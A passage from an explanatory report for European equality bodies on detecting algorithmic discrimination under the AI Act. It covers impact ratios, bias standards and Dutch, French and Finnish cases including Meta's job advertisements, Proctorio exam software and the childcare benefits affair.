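A reader can also ask how a provider closed a gap between groups. In the example, the provider could raise the ratio to 1.0 by shortlisting 960 men instead of 1,200, without shortlisting any more women. Mittelstadt calls this "levelling down", and in medicine it can mean missing more cancers in one group to equalise the statistics. A reader can spot it by comparing each group's numbers before and after the correction, if the file contains both.

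Proxies can also be hard to find. A caseworker can spot obvious proxies for sex, such as career breaks, in a list of inputs. But a model may combine hundreds of inputs, and the combination can reveal an applicant's sex even if the provider has deleted the sex column and the obvious proxies. An expert interviewed for *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), checks for this by trying to predict each candidate's sex from the remaining data. If the prediction works, the data still contain proxies. The same expert warned that correcting one bias can increase another, especially for small groups such as women from a migrant background.

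A caseworker can see that test data are unrepresentative if, for example, the 10,000 applications came from office workers in another country and the employer is hiring nurses. A specialist has to judge how far this undermines the results, and whether the smaller groups contain enough people to support any conclusion. The specialist should also check that the provider tested the software on applications it had not used for training, since a model tends to do better on examples it was trained on.

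### Why a ratio of 0.80 settles nothing in EU law

US regulators use a "four-fifths" rule of thumb, under which a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of discrimination. A provider with American customers might therefore present a ratio of 0.80 as a pass.

EU law has no such threshold. Mittelstadt collects the phrases that the EU's Court of Justice has used instead, including "considerably more", "far more" and "almost exclusively women". Judges decide case by case, often by intuition, and he thinks it difficult if not impossible to turn their phrases into numbers. One court might shift the burden of proof at a ratio of 0.80 while another might not, and a ratio of 0.85 does not make an employer safe.

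The ratio also depends on whether one compares success rates or failure rates. In *Seymour-Smith*, a 1999 case about a British employment rule, the Court said that the best approach was to compare both the proportions of men and women who could satisfy the rule and the proportions who could not. In the CV example, women are 20% less likely than men to be shortlisted, but only 5% more likely to be rejected (84% against 80%). Both figures are correct, so the applicant's lawyer will use the first and the employer's lawyer the second.

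Even if a disparity satisfies the court, the employer can still try to justify the practice. An equality body would probably do best to build its case on the women with career breaks, whose rate of 8% looks bad however it is calculated.

Unclear thresholds are one of six open challenges that Mittelstadt lists for equality bodies, and he does not expect technical standards to resolve any of them directly. The other five are:

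- **Statistics in court.** Courts generally accept statistical evidence of discrimination, but they do not admit every kind in every case.
- **Discrimination that nobody notices.** Besides isolating people from one another, software can rely on patterns that make no intuitive sense, so victims may not complain.
- **Groups that the law does not protect.** Software might charge people more because of their web browser and search history. The disparity could be severe without being illegal discrimination.
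- **Missing data.** Many organisations have no records of ethnicity, or even a reasonable estimate, to use in bias tests.
- **American concepts.** Most fairness research builds on US law, whose categories do not match those of EU law.

His advice is to insist that providers check many groups for gaps, using several measures, and to stop looking for one correct test. This suits a body without technical staff, because noticing that a provider tested only one characteristic is much easier than saying which formula it should have used.

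### Who decides which bias is "unwanted"?

Much of the detail in these files will come from harmonised standards, technical rules that European standards organisations write at the European Commission's request. Providers do not have to follow them, but those who do are presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act. The standards may specify how a provider should test for bias and what it should record, but they are unlikely to set a limit on how much bias is acceptable.

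The draft standard on bias illustrates the problem. Its scope includes "bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification", according to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias*. If the employer in the example asks for people with an uninterrupted work record, a provider could argue that low scores for career breaks are not unwanted, because they follow from the employer's request.

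Mittelstadt explains that standards bodies tend to leave contested ethical questions to each company's own risk management, partly because industry dominates these bodies and they lack democratic legitimacy. He gives the example of a skin cancer detector that works badly on darker skin. The provider could describe its purpose as screening lighter-skinned patients, or declare a lower "expected level of accuracy" for everyone else. Either way, the system would appear to work as intended. He calls this "ethics washing" and argues that the Act in effect holds providers only to standards they have set for themselves.

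That goes slightly too far. Article 10 of the Act requires providers to examine their data for biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, whether or not anyone wanted them. The employer's duties under equality law do not depend on the specification either. But he is right that a reader should treat the "intended purpose" and "expected accuracy" as claims by an interested party, which a lawyer is well placed to do.

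The most relevant standards are still unfinished. A factsheet from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, lists the quality management standard, EN 18286, as published in 2026, but those on bias, risk management, transparency and human oversight as under development. A published standard creates the presumption of compliance only after the European Commission has reviewed it and then published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

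To speed up publication, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a draft could skip the final vote if the consultation on it went well. CEN and CENELEC would then leave comments from the consultation for the next version, so an equality body that objected to the definition of bias at that stage might see no change in the first edition. The European Ombudsman has questioned the Commission about how transparent and inclusive the process is.

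Reading the standards may also cost money. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists EN 18286 for sale. The Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that four other harmonised standards had to be freely available, but Mittelstadt considered it unclear whether the ruling would extend to standards for the AI Act. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) is a free place to start. It has a table matching each requirement of the Act to the relevant standards.

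### How providers and deployers assess rights risks today

The study by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights gives some idea of what the first files may look like. Between summer 2024 and early 2025, its researchers held 38 interviews about AI in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. They interviewed 11 providers, 10 deployers, 5 organisations that were both, and 12 experts, in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. They also spoke to 18 members of the public in small focus groups and short interviews.

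None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly looked at data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks. Some also checked for bias, and those in the employment sector had the most experience of it, but the checks were often improvised. One provider used nationality to test for ethnic bias because CVs rarely state ethnicity, and admitted that it was a poor substitute. Another interviewee said of fairness measures that "with 10 different other metrics you can tell 10 different stories". Nor did the checks always lead to changes. One deployer in employment measured bias by sex and age, which raised awareness but did not change any process or policy.

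A reader who reads that audits found no bias in a system should check what the audits examined. The deployer of a system that predicts prisoners' behaviour told FRA that two audits had found no bias in the variables the system used. An outside expert said the system appeared to assign systematically higher risk to Roma prisoners. FRA's study does not establish who was right, and both could be if the auditors examined the variables and the expert looked at the results.

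Interviewees relied heavily on human oversight as a safeguard, although people tend to accept what a computer suggests. They rarely mentioned rights beyond privacy and non-discrimination. For example, nobody in education brought up the right to education, and nobody in law enforcement brought up the presumption of innocence. Equality bodies may find more in the first files than human rights institutions do, because many providers have at least considered the risk of discrimination.

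The sample is small, and the agency does not claim it is representative. The interviewees remained anonymous, so outsiders cannot check their accounts. They also described work done before the Act's duties applied, and practice may improve as the deadline approaches. But companies that agree to discuss rights with a public agency are probably more careful than average.

Some documentation may never be written because the provider decides that the rules do not cover its product. People working on the same system sometimes gave the researchers different answers about whether it was high-risk. Others doubted that their software counted as AI, which could become a common defence for simple scoring formulas. Shrishak and Pénicaud urge equality bodies to resist this defence and to read the legal definition as covering systems that use any technique, including those that do not adapt after launch.

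### Questions to put to any file

A reader without technical training can ask the questions below. The right-hand column gives answers that would support a request for testing, because they do not show whether the system disadvantages a protected group.

| Question | Answer that would support a request for a test |
|---|---|
| What did the provider design the system to do, and does the organisation use it that way? | The organisation uses it for a task, or on people, that the provider never tested |
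| Accurate compared with what? | Past human decisions that may have been discriminatory |
| What are the results for each protected group, and for combinations such as older women? | Overall figures only, or groups broad enough to hide a gap |
| Which fairness measures did the provider use, and why? | One favourable measure, with no explanation |
| Which inputs could stand in for a protected characteristic? | The provider deleted the characteristic itself and checked nothing else |
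| Who is in the test data? | Few people like the complainants |
| Which gaps did the provider accept, and on what grounds? | Lower expected accuracy for one group, with no evidence that better was impossible |
| What did the provider do about the problems it found? | A correction, but no results from after it |
| What has happened since the launch? | Monitoring that does not distinguish between groups, or results worse than in the original tests |

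If the provider probably already has a missing figure, asking for it first is quicker than requesting a test. If the provider refuses or replies that it never calculated the figure, the request for a test is stronger.

An equality body can sometimes act on a bad result without a test. In the CV example, the rates of 8% and 18% come from the provider's own figures, so the body can put them to the employer immediately and ask for a justification. It would need a test if the employer replied that career breaks were irrelevant and that these women had scored badly because their qualifications were out of date. The file cannot show whether that is true, but a test on CVs that differ only in the career break could.

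## What have equality bodies achieved in cases about algorithms?

Equality bodies in Finland, the Netherlands and France took on cases about algorithms before anyone could request a file under the AI Act. In most of the best-known cases, the equality body or a tribunal found discrimination, apparently without examining any code. They relied mainly on what organisations admitted about their systems and what outsiders found by testing them.

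| Case | What first exposed the problem | What the organisation disclosed | Who did the technical work | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Svea Ekonomi, credit scoring, Finland, 2018 | A rejected customer asked why | The factors behind the score | Nobody had to do much, because the score added up points | A binding ban, backed by a conditional fine |
| Breeze, dating app, Netherlands, 2023 | A user survey and the company's own check | How the matching worked, as far as the company knew | The company, without measuring the effect for the Institute | Advice that Breeze may and must adjust its algorithm |
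| VU Amsterdam, exam software, Netherlands, 2022–23 | A student whose face the software did not detect | Login data and a statistical report | A professor at the university | No finding against the software; an apology for the handling of the complaint |
| Meta, job advertisements, Netherlands and France, 2025 | An experiment by a campaign group | In the Dutch case, that sex can be one of the inputs | The campaign group | Two non-binding findings, which Meta has not publicly accepted |

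### A credit score made of points

In July 2015, a Finnish man in his thirties tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the lender Svea Ekonomi refused him. He asked why. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, the company first replied that it did not have to give a reason. It then explained that it had relied on a score from an outside service, and agreed that such a score could seem unfair because it ignored a person's own creditworthiness.

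The man went to Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, whose office investigated for more than a year. Neither the company's records nor the national credit register showed any missed payments, and the company had not looked at his income, so the score was the only remaining basis for its decision. The scoring service gave fewer points to people from groups in which bad credit records were more common. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. The man's age and his home in a thinly populated area also affected his score.

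A caseworker can check a score like this by hand. In an invented example, the lender requires 50 points. The man gets 14 for his sex, 13 for his language and 20 for his age and address, for a total of 47. A woman with the same language, age and address gets 20 for her sex and reaches 53. The same comparison could be made with the real score, and the tribunal that decided the case found it remarkable that the man would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish.

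The Ombudsman first tried to settle the dispute, then took it to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal, which can issue binding bans. In March 2018, the tribunal prohibited the practice and set a fine of €100,000, payable only if Svea Ekonomi continued it. Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring* classifies the case as direct discrimination on several grounds at once, which is consistent with the score's use of sex, age and language as inputs. The company announced an appeal but never filed one.

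The case also had effects outside the tribunal. According to the EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*, Finland's data protection authority ordered the company to change how it processed personal data when assessing creditworthiness and to explain the logic of its automated decisions to the complainant. Kirsi Pimiä, then Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, said in a statement on Equinet's website that other lenders used similar scoring and that her office planned to examine them.

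This is the only case here that ended in a binding order, but its system was also the easiest to understand. If the score had relied on less obvious proxies, nobody could have recalculated it by hand, and the Ombudsman would have needed outcome data or a test of the system.

### A company that reported itself

Dutch law lets a company ask the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether one of its own practices is discriminatory. Breeze, a dating app with about 30,000 active users a month, did so, and the Institute answered in September 2023.

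When the dating app Breeze surveyed its users, some complained that they saw too little ethnic diversity among their suggested matches. The company checked the app and concluded that it probably showed dark-skinned users less often than light-skinned ones. This matters more on Breeze than on most dating apps because Breeze shows each user only a handful of profiles a day, so people cannot get around the algorithm by scrolling on.

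Breeze told the Institute that its matching algorithm estimates how likely two people are to like each other, based on the text of their profiles and on whom earlier users liked. The algorithm has no access to photographs, and Breeze does not ask about ethnicity. Breeze admitted that it did not know exactly how the self-learning algorithm arrived at its estimates. Its theory was that dark-skinned users get lower estimates, and are therefore shown to fewer people, because people often prefer partners of their own ethnicity and most Breeze users are light-skinned.

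The Institute accepted this theory. It found indirect rather than direct discrimination because the algorithm had no direct information about ethnicity. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) points out that neither the Institute nor Breeze cited any research. The paper cites studies of online dating in the United States and Europe that support the assumption about preferences, and adds that recommendation software is known to promote popular items more than their popularity warrants.

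The theory is plausible, but the Institute made its finding without knowing how large the effect was or, strictly, whether it existed. The same lack of data on users' ethnicity will make it hard to check whether a correction has worked.

Breeze had asked whether it was allowed to adjust the algorithm. The Institute replied that Breeze was required to, because it had offered no justification for the disadvantage. The Institute added that the correction would not be positive discrimination, because it would only put dark-skinned users in a more equal position. This decision is advisory, as are all the Institute's decisions of this kind.

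This answer was useful to a company that wanted to fix a problem but feared that doing so would break the law. A less scrupulous company with the same suspicion could have kept quiet, and a dark-skinned user who got few matches would have had no way to tell whether the algorithm or bad luck was the cause.

### Global Witness's experiment on Facebook

The evidence against Meta, which owns Facebook, came from people who bought advertisements and looked at who saw them, rather than from voluntary disclosure by the company.

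An employer who advertises a job on Facebook chooses an audience, for example adults in the Netherlands. Facebook's algorithm then selects which members of that audience see the advertisement. Meta says that in the United States, Canada and more than 40 European countries and territories, it does not let advertisers aim job advertisements at one sex. This rule restricts only the employer's choice, so the algorithm can still show the advertisement mostly to men.

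Outsiders had reported such results for some time. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated discrimination* describes an experiment in which Facebook showed an advertisement for truck-driving jobs to 4,864 men and 386 women. In 2021, the campaign group Global Witness complained to Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission, citing similar evidence. A barrister, Schona Jolly, had concluded that the facts raised "a strong suspicion" of unlawful discrimination.

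Global Witness then extended its experiment to France, India, Ireland, the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom. It took real vacancies from the job site Indeed, gave them gender-neutral images and wording, and paid Facebook to run them. After about a week, it looked at who had seen them, as Berty Bannor of the Dutch women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann explained in an interview for Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*. The figures came from Ad Manager, Facebook's tool for showing advertisers how their campaigns are doing, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU CSOs file 4 complaints against Meta for alleged gender discrimination*.

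| Advertised job | Where | Who saw the advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | All six countries | 90.9% men |
| Preschool teacher | All six countries | 78.6% women |
| Mechanic | Netherlands | 96% men |
| Receptionist | Netherlands | 97% women |
| Chef | Netherlands | 79% men |
| Psychologist | France | 88% women |
| Pilot | France | About 75% men |

Most of these figures come from Global Witness's June 2023 announcement, which the website Ekklesia carried. The 96% for Dutch mechanics appears in *Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta*, a notice from the complainants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira.

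A caseworker can interpret these results without a statistician. For every Dutch woman who saw the mechanic's job, 24 men did. If the audience had equal numbers of men and women, the impact ratio for women was about 0.04, far worse than the 0.17 in the earlier example of a warehouse that hired only tall people.

The experiment covered a modest number of jobs for a short time, and it cannot show why the algorithm behaved as it did. But the audience for each advertisement followed the stereotype of the job, which is hard to explain without the algorithm. The advertisements for receptionists and preschool teachers, for example, went overwhelmingly to women. Meta might argue that more men than women were online that week, or that other advertisers had outbid Global Witness for women's attention, but either would have pushed every advertisement towards men.

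The experiment also cost little compared with an inspection of Meta's systems, and it used Meta's own figures, so the company could hardly dispute the counting. However, outsiders would find it much harder to repeat if Meta stopped showing advertisers a breakdown by sex in Ad Manager.

### How the burden of proof replaced access

On 12 June 2023, Global Witness and its partners complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, France's Defender of Rights and the data protection authority in each country. The Dutch Institute issued its decision 20 months later, on 18 February 2025, without anyone having examined the inner workings of Meta's system for the Institute.

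1. Global Witness showed that job advertisements reached men and women very unequally. It did not have to show what inside the algorithm caused this.
2. The Institute held that the research was enough for a presumption of indirect discrimination. From then on, Meta had to prove that it did not discriminate.
3. Meta acknowledged that sex can be one of the data points the algorithm uses. It did not refute that this data point could promote stereotypes, according to the passages that Dotto quotes in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (2025), a report for CNN.
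4. The Institute concluded that Meta had not rebutted the presumption, and therefore that it had discriminated.

If the complainants had needed to prove how the algorithm worked, they would have lost, because only Meta had that information. But the burden of proof shifted to Meta, so withholding the information weakened Meta's own defence. The company could have used its records to show how thousands of other Dutch job advertisements were distributed between men and women. It could also have tried to justify the disparity, for example by arguing that users benefit from seeing jobs that interest them. The Institute would not have needed to know which records to ask for.

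The Institute also held that Meta has a duty of care. Because the algorithm can promote stereotypes if left unchecked, Meta must monitor how far this happens and take measures to neutralise it, and it had not shown that it did (Prakken d'Oliveira, *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*). The duty of care may be the most useful idea in the case for a body without technical staff, because lawyers cannot easily judge whether an advertising algorithm is biased but can establish whether a company has tested for bias, what it found and what it did next.

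The presumption does not arise automatically. Global Witness had also found that Facebook showed some advertisements more to certain age groups, and the complaint covered age as well as sex. Bannor told Anadolu that the Institute found no age discrimination.

France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. It found that Facebook's system for distributing job advertisements treated users differently because of their sex, and it called this indirect discrimination, according to HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. The complainants, who by then included the association Femmes Ingénieures, said this seemed to be the first time a European regulator had found that a social media platform's algorithm discriminated by sex. However, the Dutch Institute had agreed with two of them eight months earlier.

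Both bodies described the discrimination as indirect, although Meta had acknowledged that sex could be an input. Equinet describes the Finnish case, where sex was also an input, as direct discrimination. One likely reason for the difference is that the Finnish tribunal knew how many points the man had lost for being a man, whereas nobody outside Meta knew how its algorithm used a person's sex, or whether it would have produced the same pattern from other data, such as what people had clicked on. The difference matters because indirect discrimination is much easier for an organisation to justify. The case against Meta succeeded because of the burden of proof, but probably with a weaker finding than an inspection of the system might have supported.

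The Dutch Institute also gave a vaguer remedy than the Finnish tribunal, which could tell the lender exactly what to stop doing. The Institute did not know which part of Meta's system needed to change, so it could only tell Meta to monitor its algorithm and neutralise the stereotypes.

### Meta's response

During the Dutch proceedings, Meta argued that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. It declined to comment to CNN after the decision. The French decision recommended measures to make job advertisements non-discriminatory and gave Meta three months to report on them. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* quoted a company spokesperson in November 2025 as saying, "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options."

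The three months ended in early 2026. Anadolu's article, published in October 2026, covers both decisions but mentions no change to the algorithm, no appeal and no court case. In it, Bannor called the Dutch decision a precedent and the first time a big technology company had to answer for itself under a European country's equal treatment law. This is a real legal achievement, but it does not show that any Dutch woman has since seen an advertisement for a mechanic's job that she would otherwise have missed.

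American authorities got further. In 2022, the US Justice Department sued Facebook over housing advertisements, and the company agreed to develop a new system to address discrimination in how its algorithm distributed them. According to Dotto, Meta has changed its algorithm for housing, job and credit advertisements in the United States because of lawsuits there. Rosie Sharpe of Global Witness called it "outrageous" that the company had not done the same everywhere.

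The comparison suggests that the European bodies mainly lacked legal power. They had evidence strong enough for a finding, and Meta had already shown in another country that it could change the system. A data scientist on either body's staff would have made little difference to Meta's willingness to comply.

The findings may still lead to an enforceable decision. Experts told CNN that a Dutch court would have to consider the Institute's findings if the case went further. Anton Ekker, a Dutch lawyer who specialises in AI, added that the data protection authority could impose fines or order changes to specific algorithms. In either case, someone would have to start a new case or finish an old one, and the complainants had already waited 20 months for the Dutch decision and nearly 28 for the French one.

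### The student and the exam software

The Institute had applied the same rule on the burden of proof in an earlier case, against VU Amsterdam, and the university won on the main point.

During the pandemic, VU Amsterdam used Proctorio, a program that monitors students through their webcams during online exams. Erasmus Magazine's *Anti cheating software could be racist says human rights institute* (2022) reported that Robin Pocornie, a Black master's student in bioinformatics, got error messages such as "face not found" and "room too dark", and that the software occasionally removed her from an exam. It worked when she shone a lamp directly at her face.

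Pocornie complained to the university, which denied that her skin colour was a factor. The university also asked Proctorio, which replied that an external investigation had cleared the software. Proctorio had not published that investigation, and the Institute could not get access to it, according to DutchNews' *Software algorithm may have discriminated student* (2022).

In an interim decision of December 2022, the Institute found that Pocornie had done enough to shift the burden of proof. She had described what happened to her, and scientific research showed that facial recognition generally works less well on darker skin. She did not need a test of Proctorio itself. PONT Data&Privacy's *Eerste keer vermoeden van algoritmische discriminatie succesvol onderbouwd* reports that the Institute said this was the first time anyone had substantiated a suspicion of algorithmic discrimination, and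 that it gave the university ten weeks to disprove it.

The university responded by analysing its login records and argued that Pocornie had not had significantly more trouble than other students taking the same exam, according to Times Higher Education's *University's use of online proctor in exams 'not discriminatory'*. One of the university's professors wrote the statistical report. In its final decision of 17 October 2023, the Institute accepted that a poor internet connection, her glasses or other things unrelated to skin colour had caused her problems. It added that Proctorio or similar software might still lead to discrimination in other situations.

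The Institute also did not blame the university for failing to have the software checked for bias before using it. It accepted that the university, under pressure from the pandemic, had relied on what Proctorio told it, as Ad Valvas reported in *'VU didn't discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint'*. This seems inconsistent with the later decision against Meta, in which the Institute faulted the company for not monitoring its own algorithm. The pandemic explains part of the difference, and the rest may be because VU Amsterdam had bought its system, whereas Meta had built its own.

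Pocornie did win on a different point, the university's handling of her complaint. The university had taken seven months to deal with it, and the Institute attributed the delay to racial discrimination. In VU Amsterdam's *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), the university apologised, promised to review its complaints procedures and said it would reconsider whether and how to hold exams remotely. It described the finding more mildly, as a failure to handle her complaint "with sufficient care".

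### Could the Institute test the university's data?

The Institute had the university's report and a critique of it by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom. The critique, requested by the Racism and Technology Center, which was supporting Pocornie, argued that the report did not prove the software was free of discrimination (Bits of Freedom, *Monthly update on human rights & tech*, 2023). The Institute therefore did not have to rely solely on the university's report, but it appears to have chosen between the two analyses without testing the software or recalculating the figures itself.

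The comparison in the report was also narrow. Bits of Freedom objected that the Institute had looked only at Pocornie's case and not at how the software worked in general. One person's record can look ordinary even if the software treats that person's group much worse than others. For example, if the software made light-skinned students restart in 5% of their exams and dark-skinned students in 15%, then over eight exams about one in three light-skinned students would have to restart at least once, and about one in four dark-skinned students would never have to.

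The Institute would have needed results for many dark-skinned students to check for such a pattern, but a university is unlikely to record its students' skin colour. The Institute also could not get Proctorio's external investigation, the other obvious source.

The Dutch broadcaster RTL Nieuws did test Proctorio's face detection and found that it worked significantly less well on Black faces, a conclusion several experts supported. PONT Data&Privacy's *RTL News* (2023) reported the result on 11 October 2023, six days before the final decision and probably too late to affect it. Proctorio reasonably objected that none of the test images came from a webcam, so the test did not resemble a real exam. But the company refused to show RTL the investigation that supposedly cleared it, so nobody outside the company could compare that investigation with RTL's test.

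The Institute may still have decided Pocornie's case correctly. It had to decide whether the software had disadvantaged her, and data about her own logins are relevant to that. An organisation must also be able to rebut a presumption of discrimination, or shifting the burden of proof would by itself decide the case. The lamp worked, which is some evidence that light on her face mattered more than her internet connection, but a badly lit room would also explain this.

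A statistical defence is difficult to assess without statistical expertise. Until the university responded, the Institute could rely on legal reasoning, published research and Pocornie's experience. It then had to decide whether a professor had chosen the right comparison. Meta's case was easier because the company offered no convincing data. A better-advised company might submit a long report showing that its algorithm meets several standards of fairness. A body without a statistician would then depend on the complainant to find someone who could challenge the report. Pocornie had the support of two campaign groups, but most complainants do not have such help.

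The way a complaint is framed also seems to matter. Pocornie complained about her own treatment, so the university could answer with her records. In the Meta case, two organisations complained about the advertising system as a whole, so evidence about any one user would not have answered them. An equality body that suspects a general problem would probably do better to investigate the system in its own name, if national law allows, than to wait for an individual complaint.

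The AI Act may eventually fill the gap in access. Its list of high-risk uses includes software that monitors students for cheating in exams. Once the postponed duties apply, the Institute might therefore be able to use Article 77 to get the provider's test results or to request a test under realistic conditions. Such a test could include students of different skin colours, some wearing glasses, using ordinary webcams in the same light.

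### Cases that nobody brings

In each of these cases, someone other than the equality body noticed the first sign of a problem, and the signs were unusually clear. Pocornie saw an error message on her screen. The Finnish borrower was refused credit, and the company eventually explained why.

The women who never saw the advertisement for a mechanic's job could not complain, because they did not know the vacancy existed. The disparity was discovered only because Global Witness paid to place advertisements and looked at the totals.

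Sometimes only insiders know that software discriminates. In October 2026, former employees of a start-up in Alsace accused it of developing recruitment software that used AI to screen out women, older people and people of African origin, according to Boursorama's *Ni femmes, ni profils "exotiques"* (2026). The company disputes the accusation. If the former employees are right, the people the software rejected would have had little chance of finding out. Technical documentation might not have helped either, since a company that discriminates on purpose is unlikely to write that down for a regulator.

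Access to data and code would not reveal every such case. The legal scholar Machiko Kanetake argues that cases go undetected partly because non-discrimination law depends so much on context. The same gap between two groups can be lawful in one job and unlawful in another, so software cannot identify illegal results on its own. Someone with legal judgement has to assess each result, and needs a reason to examine it in the first place.

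Failures are hard to count too. An authority may decline to investigate a complaint, and complaints to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces laws against workplace discrimination, are not public. Companies can also settle with a complainant or quietly withdraw a system. Three of the five decisions discussed here come from one Dutch institution, which publishes its decisions, including those that complainants lose, and accepts questions from organisations and companies as well as victims. These practices probably explain why most of the decisions are Dutch better than any particular problem with algorithms in the Netherlands does.

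The published cases show that equality bodies can win without examining a system's inner workings, but they don't show how often these bodies succeed. The list of published successes could look the same whether equality bodies heard about one harmful system in ten or one in a thousand.

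## What did three Dutch watchdogs find in the childcare benefits affair?

In the childcare benefits affair, the Dutch benefits agency, then part of the tax authority, wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded back money that many of them had been entitled to. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights received its first complaints in December 2020, more than six years after some families had lost their benefit. The National Ombudsman and the data protection authority had already investigated. The three bodies used different kinds of evidence about the same agency, so their methods can be compared.

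### The benefit and the checks on it

Dutch parents who work or study can get a contribution towards childcare costs. The agency pays it in advance and sets the final amount later. If the agency had paid too much, the law originally required it to recover the whole sum, with no room for leniency.

The Institute (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) described the agency's checks in its preliminary study, *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen* (2022). An algorithm called the risk classification model scored every application and every later change, and civil servants reviewed the high-scoring ones by hand. A simple rule known as HOTHOR ("high benefit, high risk") picked out large payments. A fraud programme called CAF investigated childminding bureaus, which match parents with childminders, along with the parents who used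 them. Staff also checked some claims before setting the final amount.

Parents whom the agency labelled as having shown "intent or gross negligence" could not get a repayment plan based on income. Between 2012 and 2019, the agency automatically applied this label to people with debts above a set amount. It labelled roughly 25,000 to 35,000 people, and a later sample suggested that about 94% of the labels were wrong.

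### The Ombudsman and the 232 families

In February 2016, a lawyer complained to the National Ombudsman that the agency was taking too long over seven objections from three of her clients. She also said it had stopped the benefits of all 232 families who used one childminding bureau in her region. *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("No power play but fair play"; van den Berg, Alhadjri and Mulder, 2017), the report by the Ombudsman's investigators, reconstructs what happened.

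Inspectors visited 20 childminders in November 2013 and the bureau in May 2014. They found gaps in the records of childcare hours, and those who visited the childminders advised the agency to call in the parents individually. On 9 July 2014, before asking any parent for evidence, the agency entered in its system that the benefit would end on 1 September.

Under the law, the agency should have asked for documents first, sent a reminder if they did not arrive, suspended payment on a concrete suspicion, and ended the benefit only after establishing that something was wrong. It told the Ombudsman that it had not asked first because parents might have "created" evidence.

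The investigators also found an internal note instructing staff to promise parents nothing, and a counter clerk's written remark that one couple's documents looked correct. The agency did not specify in its letters which documents were missing, so parents could hardly argue their case. Many parents could no longer pay their childminder once the benefit stopped, and the agency then used the unpaid bills as a reason to reclaim the benefit for the first eight months of 2014 as well. Parents filed 390 objections, and the agency missed the legal deadline in 160 cases, by 18 months on average. It upheld 51% of the objections it had decided by November 2016.

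This thorough work needed no technical skill. The investigators could check the dates of a decision and a letter against the order set by law. They were also helped by a March 2017 ruling from the Council of State, the highest administrative court, which had condemned the procedure in one family's case.

However, the investigators wrote nothing about the parents' nationality or origin, or about the risk model. The lawyer had complained about delays and the sudden end of the benefit. Looking only at the 232 families would not have revealed discrimination either, because the agency had treated them all alike. The investigators would have had to compare them with parents at other bureaus, or ask why the fraud team had chosen this bureau. They noticed that the agency had been similarly harsh in another operation, which delayed a different benefit for 3,745 families, but they saw this as a pattern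 of severity, not of discrimination.

The agency promised to change its procedure and to review cases it had rejected. The Ombudsman had also recommended an apology and some compensation for the families, but could not order either. The tax authority's later correspondence, *Geen powerplay maar fair play* (Belastingdienst, 2018), shows that the Ombudsman was still asking about apologies in April 2018. The tax news service Nextens reported that the Ombudsman again asked the responsible minister for a solution after a further Council of State ruling.

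### The data protection authority and nationality

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), investigated the narrower question of whether the agency needed to process applicants' nationality and whether it did so without discriminating. The broadcaster RTL and the newspaper Trouw had meanwhile reported suspicions of ethnic profiling involving applicants' second nationality, according to the IT news site Computable.

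The AP had stronger powers than the Ombudsman but still struggled to get answers. It opened its investigation on 25 April 2019 and sent questions about applicants' first nationality on 8 July. The agency was late, so the AP ordered it to reply by 20 September, according to an internal Ministerie van Financiën memo, *reactie op verzoek om inlichtingen inzake onderzoek Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens naar Belastingdienst/Toeslagen* (2019). When the AP published its report in July 2020, its chair, Aleid Wolfsen, said the tax authority had repeatedly misled the investigators and had not always told the truth straight away, as Nextens reported in *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*.

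The AP found three main problems, which the Institute later summarised:

- The agency unlawfully kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationality.
- The risk model gave higher scores to people who had only a foreign nationality.
- Fraud investigators routinely requested people's nationality, and in some cases searched for particular nationalities.

Members of parliament described these as three breaches of data protection law, two of them discriminatory, in questions collected by the finance committee (vaste commissie voor Financiën, 2020). In November 2021, the AP fined the tax authority €2.75 million, according to Nextens.

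The AP could reach these findings without measuring what happened to parents. An agency may need to know whether an applicant is Dutch, because the right to benefits depends partly on lawful residence. But it has no such reason to know whether a Dutch citizen is also Turkish, so keeping that information was unlawful even if nobody used it.

This also limits what the AP's findings prove. In the parliamentary questions and answers published as *Vragen van het lid Azarkan* (Azarkan and Van Rij, 2022), the government explained that until January 2015 the municipal population register passed second nationalities to the tax authority, whose general database fed the benefits system. Caseworkers could see second nationalities in that system, but the AP had not established that they used them to select people. Finding out how many extra people the model selected required a count, because a higher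 risk score for foreigners does not show that number.

### Why the files of individual parents did not show the pattern

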